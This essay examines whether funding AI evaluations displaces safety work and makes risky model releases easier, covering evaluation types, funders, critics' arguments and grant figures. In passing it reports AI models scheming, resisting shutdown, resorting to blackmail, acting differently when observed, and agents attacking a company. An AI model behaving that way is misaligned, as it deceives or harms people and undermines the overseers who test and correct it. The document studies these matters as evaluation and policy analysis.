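# Do AI evaluations replace safety work and excuse the release of risky models?

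## What AI evaluations are and what their funders hoped they would do

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, meant to inform judgements about risk. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind evaluate new models before releasing them. Outside organisations also run some evaluations, and developers often publish results in a report released with the model. Philanthropists worried about AI have paid for a good deal of this testing since 2023. Some critics think this funding has given companies an excuse to release risky models and should have gone into making the models safer.

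### Two kinds of test

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) divides tests for very large harms into capability evaluations and alignment evaluations. Its writers included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers push it to its best performance. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, began by asking whether a model could earn money, buy computing power with it, and use that power to run more copies of itself. According to TIME, METR's researchers searched for the prompts that worked best, gave the model the tools it needed, and trained it further on parts of the task, such as searching many files for a relevant piece of information. Testers call this elicitation. A model can fail a task just because testers prompted it badly, but if it failed even with all this help, METR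 felt fairly confident that it could not do the task on its own after release. The models of the time, including GPT-4, failed badly. METR used to list finding new cybersecurity exploits among the things AI systems would probably do one day, but has since removed it because they can now do it.

An alignment evaluation looks at how a model tends to behave, for example whether it lies to its user or does things nobody assigned it. To test whether a model would resist shutdown, a tester can give it a job, include an opportunity to keep itself running, and record what it does. Researchers call this kind of setup a honeypot. It is a better test than asking the model whether it would object to a shutdown. Shevlane and colleagues thought a reassuring answer proved little, since the same model might act differently once it had a real opportunity to avoid being shut down. Researchers need many honeypots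 because good behaviour in one setting does not guarantee good behaviour in the next, so Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment evaluations to be the harder kind to build.

They also offered a rule of thumb for combining the two, which is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. To release such a model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence from alignment evaluations that the model will behave as intended.

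The controls belong to a different category, mitigation, which covers anything that lowers the risk itself: changed training, safeguards on use, better security, restricted access, or a decision not to release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* gives an example. If a model looks very capable at hacking or biology, the developer may make it decline certain tasks for the general public. The refusals are the mitigation, while the test that revealed the hacking skill left the model unchanged. Checking whether the refusals hold up is another evaluation. The same team may do all three in a week, which is one reason people confuse them.

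### Who tests and who pays

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies the most advanced AI agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks on their own, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research concentrates on "scheming", which its *About Apollo* defines as AI systems "covertly pursuing misaligned objectives". The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The funder at the centre of the dispute is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. When it announced the new name, it said it had helped its main backers, Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, give away over $4 billion across all causes (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Tuna and Moskovitz give through their foundation, Good Ventures.

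Most of this work is recent. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral outside body should develop evaluations. The team she founded, ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release. It started inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy supported, and became METR when it split off in December 2023. Apollo received its startup money from Open Philanthropy in June 2023 to research how to evaluate whether models are aligned and safe, with a focus on detecting deceptive ones, according to the grant record, *Apollo Research*. The British government launched its institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November and called it the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The same month as the summit, Open Philanthropy opened a call for new benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a way of scoring them) for AI agents,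 and later said it had spent roughly $25 million on the call. A second call, for better capability evaluations generally, followed in early 2025. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that Apollo was changing from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social mission, and had raised money from investors to build safety products alongside its research.

### From training to release

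Before releasing a model, a developer usually trains it, tests it, compares the results with a threshold, adds protections, and publishes a system card, roughly in that order. Suppose the model turns out to be good at breaking into computer systems.

Testing can start before the main training does. Shevlane and colleagues, whose paper lays out the whole process, wanted developers to test weaker models first, either earlier products or small experimental ones, and use the results to forecast what the full model could do. Staff could then repeat the tests at regular intervals during the training run. A developer that follows this advice might anticipate the hacking skill well before the model has it.

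The finished model then goes through a fuller round of testing. The developer's own staff test it, and Shevlane and colleagues thought them irreplaceable because they know the design and have deeper access to the model than an outsider who only sends it requests. Outside evaluators add a fresh perspective and specialist knowledge. To test hacking ability, they might use Cybench, one of the benchmarks that came out of the 2023 call. It is a set of multi-step security exercises, the hardest of which take people days. The British and American governments' AI institutes both used Cybench when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, according to Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, the text of the 2025 call.

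The developer then compares the results with a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which it has said it will add protections or stop. Developers publish their thresholds, and the protections linked to each, in a policy called a safety framework. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. METR prototyped the approach, and by February 2025, according to a list METR published that month, Amazon, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI also had policies. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, proposed tasks that would take a competent human expert roughly two to eight hours, to test whether a model could gather resources, find its way around computer systems, carry out a strategy and avoid shutdown.

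Coefficient Giving calls these promises "if-then commitments". If a model can do a certain thing, the company takes a certain step, such as tightening its security or pausing the training of more powerful models until safety measures are in place. Part of the appeal is political. People who expect AI progress to stall and people who expect AI to surpass humans soon can sign the same promise, because it requires no action unless a model gains the specified capability.

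If the hacking model does cross it, the developer has several options, including those that Shevlane and colleagues list. Staff can study why the skill emerged. They can change the training data or methods, though the change should fix the underlying problem and not just the test score. The company can train a smaller model instead, limit who can use the model and what they can ask for, or protect it better against theft. It can also decide against release. Whatever it chooses, someone should test again. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of tests and fixes that continues until the developer decides.

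A system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, gives the test results and the reasons for release. The developer then releases the model, ideally in stages, first to a few users and later to everybody. Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluation to continue after release, because people find uses that no tester thought of and developers keep updating models and connecting them to new tools. In their scheme, a developer could still restrict or withdraw the model at any time.

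### Four hopes for testing

A test lowers risk only if somebody acts on the result. This is one reason Shevlane and colleagues called evaluation necessary but not sufficient. They and the early funders had four groups in mind who could act on results: developers, lawmakers, researchers and the public.

Developers would use the tests to decide when to stop or add protections. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that bad enough results should delay a planned training run or pause one already under way. They said a well-run developer would therefore have other useful work ready for the idle computers, and would avoid promising customers or investors a particular model on a particular date. Some funders had the same use in mind. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funded Barnes's team, wrote in its grant record, *Alignment Research Center* (2023), that one of the project's aims was to "create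 metrics that labs can make commitments around".

Lawmakers had a more basic need for an agreed way of telling which models are dangerous. Without one, a law against releasing such models is hard to write and harder to enforce. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed basing safety standards on assessments of the dangerous capabilities a model has or could have, and of how far people can control it. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that governments require outside audits of the most capable models. They also imagined regulators adding to a list of banned training methods when a developer reported an alarming result. Governments were receptive to testing. As TIME reported, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for safety tests, and the declaration that 29 countries signed at Bletchley Park listed testing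 among the duties of developers of the most powerful systems.

Evaluations were also meant to help researchers learn what to fix. Shevlane and colleagues cited the early findings of gender and racial bias in AI models, which helped start new areas of research. They hoped that published results on, say, a model's awareness of its own situation would do the same for alignment. Apollo's record fits that hope reasonably well. In 2024 it published what it describes as the first evidence that leading models can scheme, and in 2025 it worked with OpenAI on ways to reduce the behaviour.

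Open Philanthropy wrote most about its hope that evaluations would warn the public. Its 2023 call started from a disagreement among experts. Some thought AI agents would outperform human professionals at nearly everything within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few industries. Existing benchmarks could not settle this disagreement. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, worried and sceptical experts had made the same predictions about scores on well-known tests and still could not agree about the danger. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted tests on which a high score would make sceptics take the risk seriously and a low score would let worried experts relax for the time being. If that worked, policymakers would have a scientific consensus to draw on and everyone would get "advance notice" of trouble.

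Three requirements followed from this aim. The tasks had to resemble real work closely enough that a score meant something outside the test, which psychologists call construct validity. The hardest tasks had to be consequential, such as Mustafa Suleyman's suggestion, mentioned in the call, of telling an AI system to make a million dollars. And scores had to climb gradually as models improved, since a benchmark that jumps from near zero to near perfect gives no warning. One grant under the call went to Carnegie Mellon University for a benchmark of web-based tasks from the work of software engineers, managers and accountants. The call excluded proposals to measure a model's values or alignment, or whether agents refuse harmful requests. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how competent the agents were when they did not refuse. It considered the objection that such benchmarks might speed up dangerous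 AI, and decided that the benefits were larger.

It is less clear how much the funder was counting on developers to act. Its review of 2024 noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, and the American and British governments were already using some of the benchmarks it had paid for. But when Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* announced the second call on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter dismissed the companies' safety frameworks as "safety-washing", and the post's author did not defend them. The author replied that the labs were not the main audience for evaluation results, and that deployment decisions should not depend on voluntary frameworks in the long term. The author said the tests provide some evidence about how likely a catastrophe is and inform many kinds of governance proposals, including company policies, but that the tests would have to become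 harder and more robust before people could rely on them.

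## The argument, premise by premise

The commenter who called the companies' frameworks "safety-washing" left it at that, but other critics have argued the case against testing at length. Their argument has four premises:

1. Money and people spent on testing AI models would otherwise go into making models safer or into getting AI regulated.
2. A passed test does not show that a model is safe.
3. Nothing obliges a developer to act on a bad result.
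4. People accept a release more readily when somebody has tested the model.

The conclusion is that paying for tests can leave the world less safe than it would have been without them.

A critic can drop some of these premises and still have a complaint. If testing takes money away from fixes and developers ignore the results, the funder has wasted its money and the world is less safe than it could have been, but the tests themselves have hurt nobody. To show that tests do damage, the critic also has to show that somebody allowed a release because of them and that passing them is weak evidence of safety. If a pass did show that a model was safe, people would be right to relax.

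### Who holds which version

Gabriel Alfour goes furthest, arguing that donors should stop putting new money into evaluations. He finds it plausible that the work should stop altogether, and suggests that donors support ControlAI, an AI policy nonprofit, instead. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) complained that most lawmakers and members of the public had never heard of the extinction risks from superintelligence, while AI policy organisations worried about respectability. He followed it the same year with an essay on why he thinks evaluation regimes are bad. Alfour co-founded the AI safety startup Conjecture in 2022 and advises ControlAI, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. He discloses the advisory role, and he also came up with ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, a campaign to inform lawmakers about extinction risks. Donors should know about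 his interest in ControlAI, though it doesn't settle whether he is right.

Alfour's argument starts from a document in which Apollo Research explained how its evaluations were supposed to reduce risk. Apollo assumed, among other things, that regulations would require independent audits and action after a worrying result. Alfour answered that no such regulation exists. He argued that evaluators therefore depend on other people to make it illegal to release dangerous systems, and meanwhile draw attention and money away from those people. As far as he knew, no outside evaluation had forced a company to block, postpone or restrict a model. He also thinks that evaluators cannot be independent because they rely on the companies for access, and that outsiders take the evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that nothing is urgent.

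Alfour holds all four premises, but he thinks the work that testing displaces is political. He would spend the money on warning lawmakers about the risk of extinction and on getting superintelligence banned, and he says little about technical fixes.

Several commenters on the essay said Alfour was wrong about the law. One listed the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and statutes in Texas and South Korea, and said evaluators had often helped to get such laws passed. Another pointed out that the code of practice under the EU's act calls for outside evaluations. Alfour answered the first commenter on two other points but not on this one. The list doesn't fully answer his objection, because Apollo had assumed both an audit and a duty to act on it, and a law can require an audit without requiring anyone to act on the results.

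Alfour also uses test results himself. He says ControlAI's campaigning now tends to draw on a report by Palisade, a research group, about models resisting shutdown, and on Anthropic's finding that models would resort to blackmail. Both results come from tests of how models behave, so they are alignment evaluations. He seems to object specifically to outside groups checking models before release on terms the companies set, and describing the companies as partners, rather than to testing in general. One commenter who broadly agreed with him made the same point, arguing that the money given to METR and Apollo would have done more good at Palisade.

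Thomas Barnes holds a more modest version of the argument. In 2024 he reviewed Open Philanthropy's grants and found that about two-thirds of that year's technical safety money had gone to evaluations and benchmarks. In a footnote, he worried that all this testing might give people an excellent understanding of how and when frightening AI systems emerge without preventing anyone from building them or prompting any action once they existed. He compared testing with research that makes systems safer directly, such as work on controlling them or making them robust. His footnote supports the charge that the money is wasted, but he did not say that testing makes releases more acceptable.

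A member of Open Philanthropy's staff replied to him, conceding that evaluations create no new technical methods for making AI safer. But the staff member said that results can show people what a model is capable of and where the trend is heading, which could persuade them to put more effort into safeguards, especially those that cost money. The two therefore disagree about whether evaluation results make people willing to pay for safeguards.

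A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum who supported the field raised a worry close to Barnes's. They wanted every test to be scientifically rigorous, be informative over a wide range of ability, measure something clearly worrying, and motivate a useful response. They often saw proposals that failed all four criteria. They also expected model releases, demonstrations and near-disasters to prompt more action than test scores. Even so, they wanted funders to keep supporting talented people who work on evaluations, and hoped to change which tests those people built.

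Anton Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, likes evaluations more than any of these critics but shares some of their fears. When OpenAI's o1 was new, he wrote that no jurisdiction required a model to achieve particular test results before release. He calls evaluations a cornerstone of safety policy because without them lawmakers have only crude ways of deciding which models to restrict, and his essay doesn't suggest that funders should stop paying for them. He fears, among other things, that releasing models after alarming results will get everybody used to ignoring such results. To prevent this, he would attach a recommendation to each evaluation, ranging from "don't release this at all" to release without limits.

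Leicht also argues that a bad result can help a company. OpenAI wants people to believe it is on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work. A finding that its model can scheme and plan makes that easier to believe. Developers can encourage such findings by choosing how much access to give testers and which results to feature in a system card. If he is right, testing can ease a release even when the model does badly, because the public hears that the product is powerful.

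Good results may have the more obvious effect of reassuring people too much. One reader who thought Alfour had overstated his case suggested that evaluators see their work as harmless because they only report facts. But a newcomer who hears from an evaluator that a certain model cannot yet cause a certain catastrophe may end up less worried about AI than they should be, even if the evaluator is honest and the result is correct. The reader admitted that choosing facts for their effect on the audience is a poor basis for decisions. Open Philanthropy had counted reassurance as a benefit, since it wanted low scores to let worried experts relax for the time being. Whether the reader or Open Philanthropy is right depends on whether people remember that the reassurance is temporary.

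Legal scholars have a related debate about how the language of testing helps the people who use it. In *The Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) discuss how talking about AI evaluations as though they were standards legitimates proposals for governing AI, and where it hides important policy decisions.

### Who has to prove what

Alfour's most distinctive charge is that testing takes the burden of proof off the companies and puts it on the public.

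Alfour begins with the 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists warned that AI could cause human extinction. They disagree widely about how likely this is, when the first AGI might arrive and how to make it safe. Alfour thinks this shows that the field hasn't yet worked out its basic facts. If experts in such a field warn that everyone could die, he thinks society should be cautious, and a company that wants to continue should first prove beyond doubt that its research will not kill people.

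Alfour says evaluators do this backwards. The company carries on by default, and an outside group has to show that a specific model is dangerous before anyone asks the company to change course. If the group finds nothing, or runs out of time, the release goes ahead. Evaluators also don't claim to prove that a model is safe. Alfour quotes the UK AI Security Institute's statement that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'". He adds that many experts expect the danger to come during development, in which case a test shortly before release would be too late.

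The best reply came from the commenter who had listed the laws. In countries with a common-law tradition, companies may generally do what no law forbids, and anyone who wants a new law must persuade legislators to pass it. The burden was therefore on the public before METR or Apollo existed. The commenter wanted companies to be far more cautious and was sympathetic to a pause, but doubted that one was achievable. They compared the situation to drug regulation. American drug makers once sold more or less what they liked, and the government could make them prove their products safe and effective only after weaker laws had prepared the way and a disaster had caused an outcry. On this view, evaluators are preparing the way for a strict AI regulator.

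Others added that regulation is easier when working evaluators already exist, because lawmakers then only have to make a voluntary arrangement compulsory. Without an agreed way of identifying dangerous models, a legislature could still create an agency with broad powers and let it work out the details, but this takes more political will and may produce a slow bureaucracy that achieves little.

Alfour and his commenters disagree partly because he is saying where the burden of proof ought to lie, and they are saying where it lies now. The commenters seem right about the law, because testing cannot relieve companies of a burden they never had. But testing could still make the present arrangement look more reasonable than it is, and people who believe somebody is checking the models may feel less need to demand proof from those who build them. That is a claim about public opinion and legislatures,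 and Alfour supports it mainly with his own experience. He reports that lay people and many policymakers find the case for caution obvious, and that people close to the companies find it less so.

Testing is also compatible with the arrangement Alfour prefers. *Shifting the burden of proof*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that companies should have to prove their models safe, and concluded that they should therefore have to develop the tests. The post conceded that nobody yet had concrete answers about what evidence would prove a model safe beyond a reasonable doubt, but mentioned understanding its internal decision-making fully, or nearly so, as one possibility. Under a rule like that, a company that could not produce the evidence would have to withhold its model. Alfour's complaint is therefore that companies now release models when tests are missing or inconclusive,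 when he thinks they should have to withhold them.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers make it easier to see how much this matters. Suppose a model has a probability of 0.1 of being dangerous. Releasing it gains the world 10 if it is safe and loses 200 if it is dangerous, while withholding it is worth 0. On average, releasing the model untested is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11.

A sensible developer would withhold it.

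Now add a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. The developer treats it as a gate, which means that it releases the model only if the model passes. Every safe model still gets out, and so does one dangerous model in five. The average is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 200 = 9 − 4 = +5.

Whether the test has done any good also depends on what the developer would have done without it and what they do with the result. The table shows the change the test makes in each case.

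| | Developer obeys the result | Developer releases whatever the result |
|---|---|---|
| Would have released the model untested | +16 | 0 |
| Would have withheld the model untested | +5 | −11 |

The right-hand side depends on the critics' premises. The 0 represents Barnes's worry that the test changes nothing, because the developer was going to release the model anyway and nothing obliges it to stop. The −11 depends on a further premise, that testing makes a release more acceptable. Without a test, the developer would have harmlessly withheld the model, but once it can say that it ran tests, it feels able to make the bad decision to release. The same loss occurs if a regulator, a board or a large customer would have blocked the untested model but is reassured that a test exists.

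Real cases will fall somewhere between these corners. Let *w* be the chance that somebody would have kept the untested model from release, and *q* the chance that the developer obeys the result. With the test, the average is 5 if the developer obeys and −11 if it doesn't, which comes to 16*q* − 11. Without the test it is 11*w* − 11. The test therefore changes the average by

16*q* − 11*w*.

If there was a 50% chance that somebody would have stopped the untested model, the test helps as long as the developer follows its result more than about 34% of the time. If somebody would certainly have stopped the model, the threshold is about 69%.

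This formula is a problem for the harshest critics. The more certain they are that companies will release whatever they build, the smaller *w* becomes, and the harder it is for a test to do damage. At *w* = 0, an ignored test only wastes money. Alfour can reply that lawmakers might have banned dangerous systems if evaluators hadn't distracted them, but then he needs evidence that such a ban had a real chance and that testing reduced it. One commenter suggested an argument he might have made, that groups which have to get along with AI companies develop a culture that makes useful regulation less likely, but said he had not connected the steps.

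The argument also relies on the premise that a pass does not show safety. How much this matters depends on the quality of the test. With these numbers, releasing a model is a good bet only if its chance of being dangerous is below about 4.8%. A model that passes a test that catches 80% of dangerous models has about a 2.2% chance of being dangerous, so releasing it makes sense even though it isn't proven safe. If the test caught only 55% of dangerous models, a model that passed would be right at the limit. If it caught fewer than that, a developer that always obeyed the test would do worse than one that withheld every model, but still better than one that released every model untested, because it would catch some of the dangerous ones.

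The 55% depends heavily on the size of the loss. Someone thinking about extinction will not accept 200 as the figure. If the loss were 20,000 and all else stayed the same, a test would have to catch more than 99.5% of dangerous models for following its results to be better than withholding. This is roughly why Alfour asks for proof beyond doubt. Many people who disagree with him about evaluations probably disagree with him first about the size of the loss.

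So far the example has left out the cost of the test. To include the premise about displaced money, suppose the grant that paid for the test could instead have paid for a fix that halves the chance of danger, from 0.1 to 0.05. An untested release would then be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −0.5, which is 10.5 better than before. For a developer that would otherwise release everything, the fix is far more useful than a test it ignores, but somewhat less useful than one it acts on. The fix would match the test the developer acts on if it cut the chance of danger to about 2.4%.

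The comparison slightly favours the fix because it assumes that the developer adopts it. If a company is free to ignore a bad test result, it is also free to ignore a safety method that a charity paid for, and it has more reason to if the method makes the model slower or less useful. Somebody also has to find out whether the fix worked. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) describes this as the job of evaluation and says it is as important as developing the safety techniques. Combining the fix with an 80% test that the developer obeys raises the average to 7.5, higher than either achieves alone. A funder with a limited budget may still have to choose between them, and the better choice depends on how likely the developer is to obey the test.

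### Similar complaints

People often confuse this argument with other complaints about AI companies and AI tests, but they should be considered separately because their remedies are different.

Safety-washing is the broadest of these concepts. *Beware safety-washing* defines it as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that a company prioritizes safety, when this isn't so. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", and one of the post's examples of greenwashing is a hotel that asks guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment and saves money on laundry. An AI company can safety-wash without testing anything. It might publicize a new safety team but give it little power, or talk about "safety" when it means that its chatbot is polite. The harms overlap with those that critics of evaluation describe. People feel secure when they shouldn't, and companies that already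 have a good reputation lose a reason to earn it.

The argument about funding tests, however, does not assume that anyone is misleading others. Even if the evaluator is competent, the system card accurate and the funder sincere, a release can become more acceptable because people hear "tested" and think "safe". Exposing a dishonest company would not solve that problem. Safety-washing is also a charge against companies, whereas this argument is mainly about what donors should do with their money.

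Another complaint is that the tests are inaccurate. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues review the problems with benchmarks used to judge the performance and safety of AI systems. Such criticism usually leads to demands for better tests, and so for more spending on them. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* calls for better methods of evaluating and aligning AI. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim argues against giving up on evaluation. He says the alternatives are to go by impressions, leave AI unregulated by default, or let the industry regulate itself. Even a bad evaluation gives some information if the people who receive it understand what it measured.

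Accuracy matters to the premise that a pass is not proof, but a more accurate test doesn't help if developers ignore the results. In the worked example, a perfect test would be worth 9 to a developer that acted on its results, but a developer that released everything would still be at −11. *The limits of black-box evaluations* divides company safety plans into monitoring models with evaluations and acting on the results. Complaints about accuracy concern the monitoring, while Barnes and Alfour worry mostly about whether companies will act.

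Leicht raises a difficulty that falls somewhere between the two. People can agree that a test was accurate but disagree about what it showed. If a model schemes when testers set it up to scheme, people who were already worried see a dangerous new ability, while others say the testers prompted the behavior. He thinks both reactions are too simple, since the ability may just reflect general progress, but users also prompt models to do strange things. Until this dispute is settled, it will be hard to agree on how much scheming should bar a model from release. He suggests that evaluators pay more attention to what models are likely to do and explain how much harm a model's help would add in practice.

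The last complaint is that benchmarks speed up AI, because developers can use a hard, realistic benchmark to tell whether their products are improving. In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, a forum user called defun (2024) objected that at least two grants from Open Philanthropy's call for agent benchmarks had gone to professors who were developing agents themselves. One gave Princeton University $1,045,620 for a benchmark of how well agents handle software engineering. Open Philanthropy had accepted the risk of speeding up AI when it opened the call.

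If the objection is right, evaluations do harm by helping developers build more capable models, whatever they decide about release. Suppose better benchmarks led to a model whose chance of being dangerous was 0.2, rather than the 0.1 in the worked example. Releasing it after it passed the 80% test would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 200 = 0, no better than withholding it, even though the developer followed the test result. The objection applies to some tests much more than others. A benchmark that rewards an agent for finishing office work gives developers a target, while a test of whether a model lies to its user is less likely to help them build a more capable one.

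## Whether paying for tests takes money and effort from fixes

The main evidence that testing takes money from fixes is Thomas Barnes's count of Open Philanthropy's grants. In October 2024 Barnes spent a few hours going through the funder's public database. He found $28 million of grants for technical AI safety that year and classed 68% of it, about $19 million, as evaluations and benchmarks. The remaining $9 million or so went to other work, including interpretability (research into what happens inside a model), robustness, forecasting and training new researchers.

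Excluding evaluations, Barnes counted $62.1 million of technical safety grants in 2022 and $43.4 million in 2023. He projected $10.8 million for 2024, which would be a fall of more than 80% in two years. He concluded that very few of the grants went directly to making sure that AI systems are aligned, controllable or built safely.

### How far to trust the count

Barnes separated policy grants from the rest and sorted the rest by research topic, mostly going by each grant's name. He warned readers that his list contained errors. Some grants would have been hard to classify even with care. Apollo Research, for example, received its startup money to work on evaluations, and two years later it was helping OpenAI train models not to act covertly.

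The database was also incomplete. A member of the funder's staff commented under Barnes's post that the 2024 total was not directly comparable with earlier years, because two months of the year remained and some approved grants were not yet on the website. Barnes seems to have allowed for the missing months, since $10.8 million is roughly the ten-month total for other grants scaled up to twelve months, but he could not account for the unlisted grants. Another commenter pointed out that the funder paid for a lot of training for safety researchers through a separate programme.

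The $28 million figure was probably a much larger underestimate than the staff member thought. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, put the year's commitments to technical safety research at roughly $50 million. A year later, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gave the figure as $46 million. Berger said about $25 million had gone to benchmarks for AI agents. That was about half of the money, and it left $21 million to $25 million for other technical work, around twice what Barnes had projected but still far below the $62.1 million of 2022. Even less may have gone to work other than evaluations, because the $25 million covers only benchmarks of what agents can do, and some of the rest could have paid for other kinds of evaluation.

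Most of the evaluation grants came from one call for agent benchmarks, which Open Philanthropy opened in November 2023. A large call on a narrow subject skews a funder's grants in the year they go out, so 2024 is a poor guide to what Open Philanthropy usually funds. Still, opening that call was a choice, and Open Philanthropy could have opened one for safety methods first.

### Whether the benchmarks crowded out fixes

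A high share of spending on testing doesn't prove that testing displaced work on fixes. Suppose a funder spends $9 million on fixes and nothing on tests one year, then $9 million on fixes and $19 million on tests the next. Testing now gets 68% of the total, but spending on fixes hasn't fallen. Testing displaces fixes only if the two compete for something the funder can't easily get more of, such as its budget or the time of the people who assess proposals.

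A lack of money doesn't seem to have been the obstacle in 2024. Berger admitted that the organisation had spent too slowly on technical safety and was now "playing catchup". He blamed difficulty hiring qualified senior people, disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants, and slowness to notice that better AI models were making such research more promising. He also said it was an open question whether to advise Good Ventures, the main backer, to spend significantly faster on AI risk, which would depend largely on finding good projects that could use the money. A funder in that position could presumably have paid for both the benchmarks and more fixes.

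Barnes's own figures also make it hard to blame the benchmarks for the whole decline. Other technical grants fell by $18.7 million in 2023, when the benchmark call had only just opened, and by another $32.6 million in 2024 on his projection. Evaluation grants come to about $23 million when scaled up to a full year in the same way. Even if all of this money had come from other research, about $10 million of the 2024 fall and nearly all of the 2023 fall would need another explanation. Disappointment with earlier grants is a plausible one, but it won't reassure critics much, because it means that the funder cut back on fixes partly by choice.

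Staff time seems more likely than money to have been in short supply. A forum post guessed that the funder had perhaps one full-time grantmaker in technical safety. In reply, Peter Favaloro, who took over the funder's technical safety grants in late 2024, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held the work back for a year or two, partly because the funder had trouble hiring technical people. With so few grantmakers, time spent reading benchmark proposals would leave less time to look for people with promising safety methods. If so, testing could have displaced fixes even though money was plentiful.

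But Favaloro added that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. If he was right, a grantmaker who skipped the benchmark call might have found few fixes to support in the time saved.

It is difficult to know how much weight to give this, because researchers write proposals partly in response to what funders ask for. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving's *TAIS RFP* (2025) asked for technical safety research in 21 areas. The funder expected to spend roughly $40 million in five months and said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. Coefficient Giving (2025) also offered money for new research organisations. By the end of the year the funder had given $157 million for technical safety, more than three times the 2024 total, through more than 200 grants. Some of those projects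 would surely have been possible a year earlier if anyone had asked for them. The funder says models had improved enough for researchers to run useful experiments on them, so the main shortage was now money and talented people rather than good research directions.

Both explanations could be partly true. The second call for evaluations ran in the same months as the broad call for technical safety research, so a larger team could apparently look for tests and fixes at once. In 2024, the benchmark call probably took some of a very small team's attention away from other research, but displaced much less than $19 million worth of fixes.

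Gabriel Alfour wants donors to pay for political work, so his version of the premise needs a different comparison. The funder already had a separate team for AI governance and policy, which ran its own first call for proposals in 2024. There is little reason to think that the technical money would otherwise have gone to a campaign for banning superintelligence. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, say they want rules in proportion to the risk and often find proposals aimed at smaller-scale harms too restrictive. They think governments are crucial to reducing catastrophic risks, but the bills they name as examples, such as California's SB 53, would require large developers to adopt safety practices, which is much weaker than a ban. But if an individual donor with $10,000 to give chooses METR over ControlAI, ControlAI has $10,000 less than it would otherwise have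 had.

### The money since 2024

The sums have grown so much that Barnes's count now covers only a small part of the field's history. But published totals include different things, so it is easy to compare the wrong ones.

| What the figure covers | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety without evaluations (Barnes) | $62.1m | $43.4m | $10.8m, projected | – | – |
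| All technical safety (Coefficient Giving) | – | – | $46m | $157m | – |
| Technical safety, security and field-building, including evaluations | – | – | $168m | $351m | over $1bn, expected |

The last row comes from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its $168 million for 2024 is six times Barnes's $28 million mostly because it includes more kinds of work, such as programmes that train researchers. Comparing Barnes's figure with the $1 billion expected for 2026 would therefore greatly exaggerate the growth. The growth is still large, since the funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, as much as in all of 2025.

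Critics would most like to know how much of this money pays for tests and how much for fixes, but neither the chief executive's letter nor the 2026 update breaks it down by type of work. There is therefore no newer figure to replace the 68%. Repeating Barnes's count would also be harder now. Berger warned in 2025 that the public database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture, because it generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of the funds the organisation raised or directed in 2024 and more than $200 million in 2025.

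The individual grants it has announced go mostly to fixes. The largest is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that aims to make alignment research more rigorous. Resolution says $108 million of this is certain and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. Redwood Research, known for its work on AI control (ways of using a model safely even if it is working against its operators), is receiving more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI and builds benchmarks, is receiving $68 million over three years. Across these three grants, fixes get more than three times as much as measurement. But the three grants make up less than a third of the year's expected total, and the funder picked them as examples of its ambition.

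The labels also don't fit perfectly. Epoch will use part of its grant to study the economics of AI. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face, which is closer to evaluation than to inventing a safety method. Resolution hopes either to make alignment more reliable or to find evidence of why it is hard, and the second result would serve as a warning without fixing anything.

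Tests and fixes can still compete, because the funder still calls staff time the main limit on its work and its chief executive acknowledges that some budget decisions remain zero-sum. Dollar totals are a poor guide to how much they compete, because a huge grant need not take much longer to approve than a small one. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, and it is larger than all of the funder's technical safety giving in 2025, which was spread across more than 200 grants. A few dozen small benchmark grants might take more of a grantmaker's time than Resolution's did.

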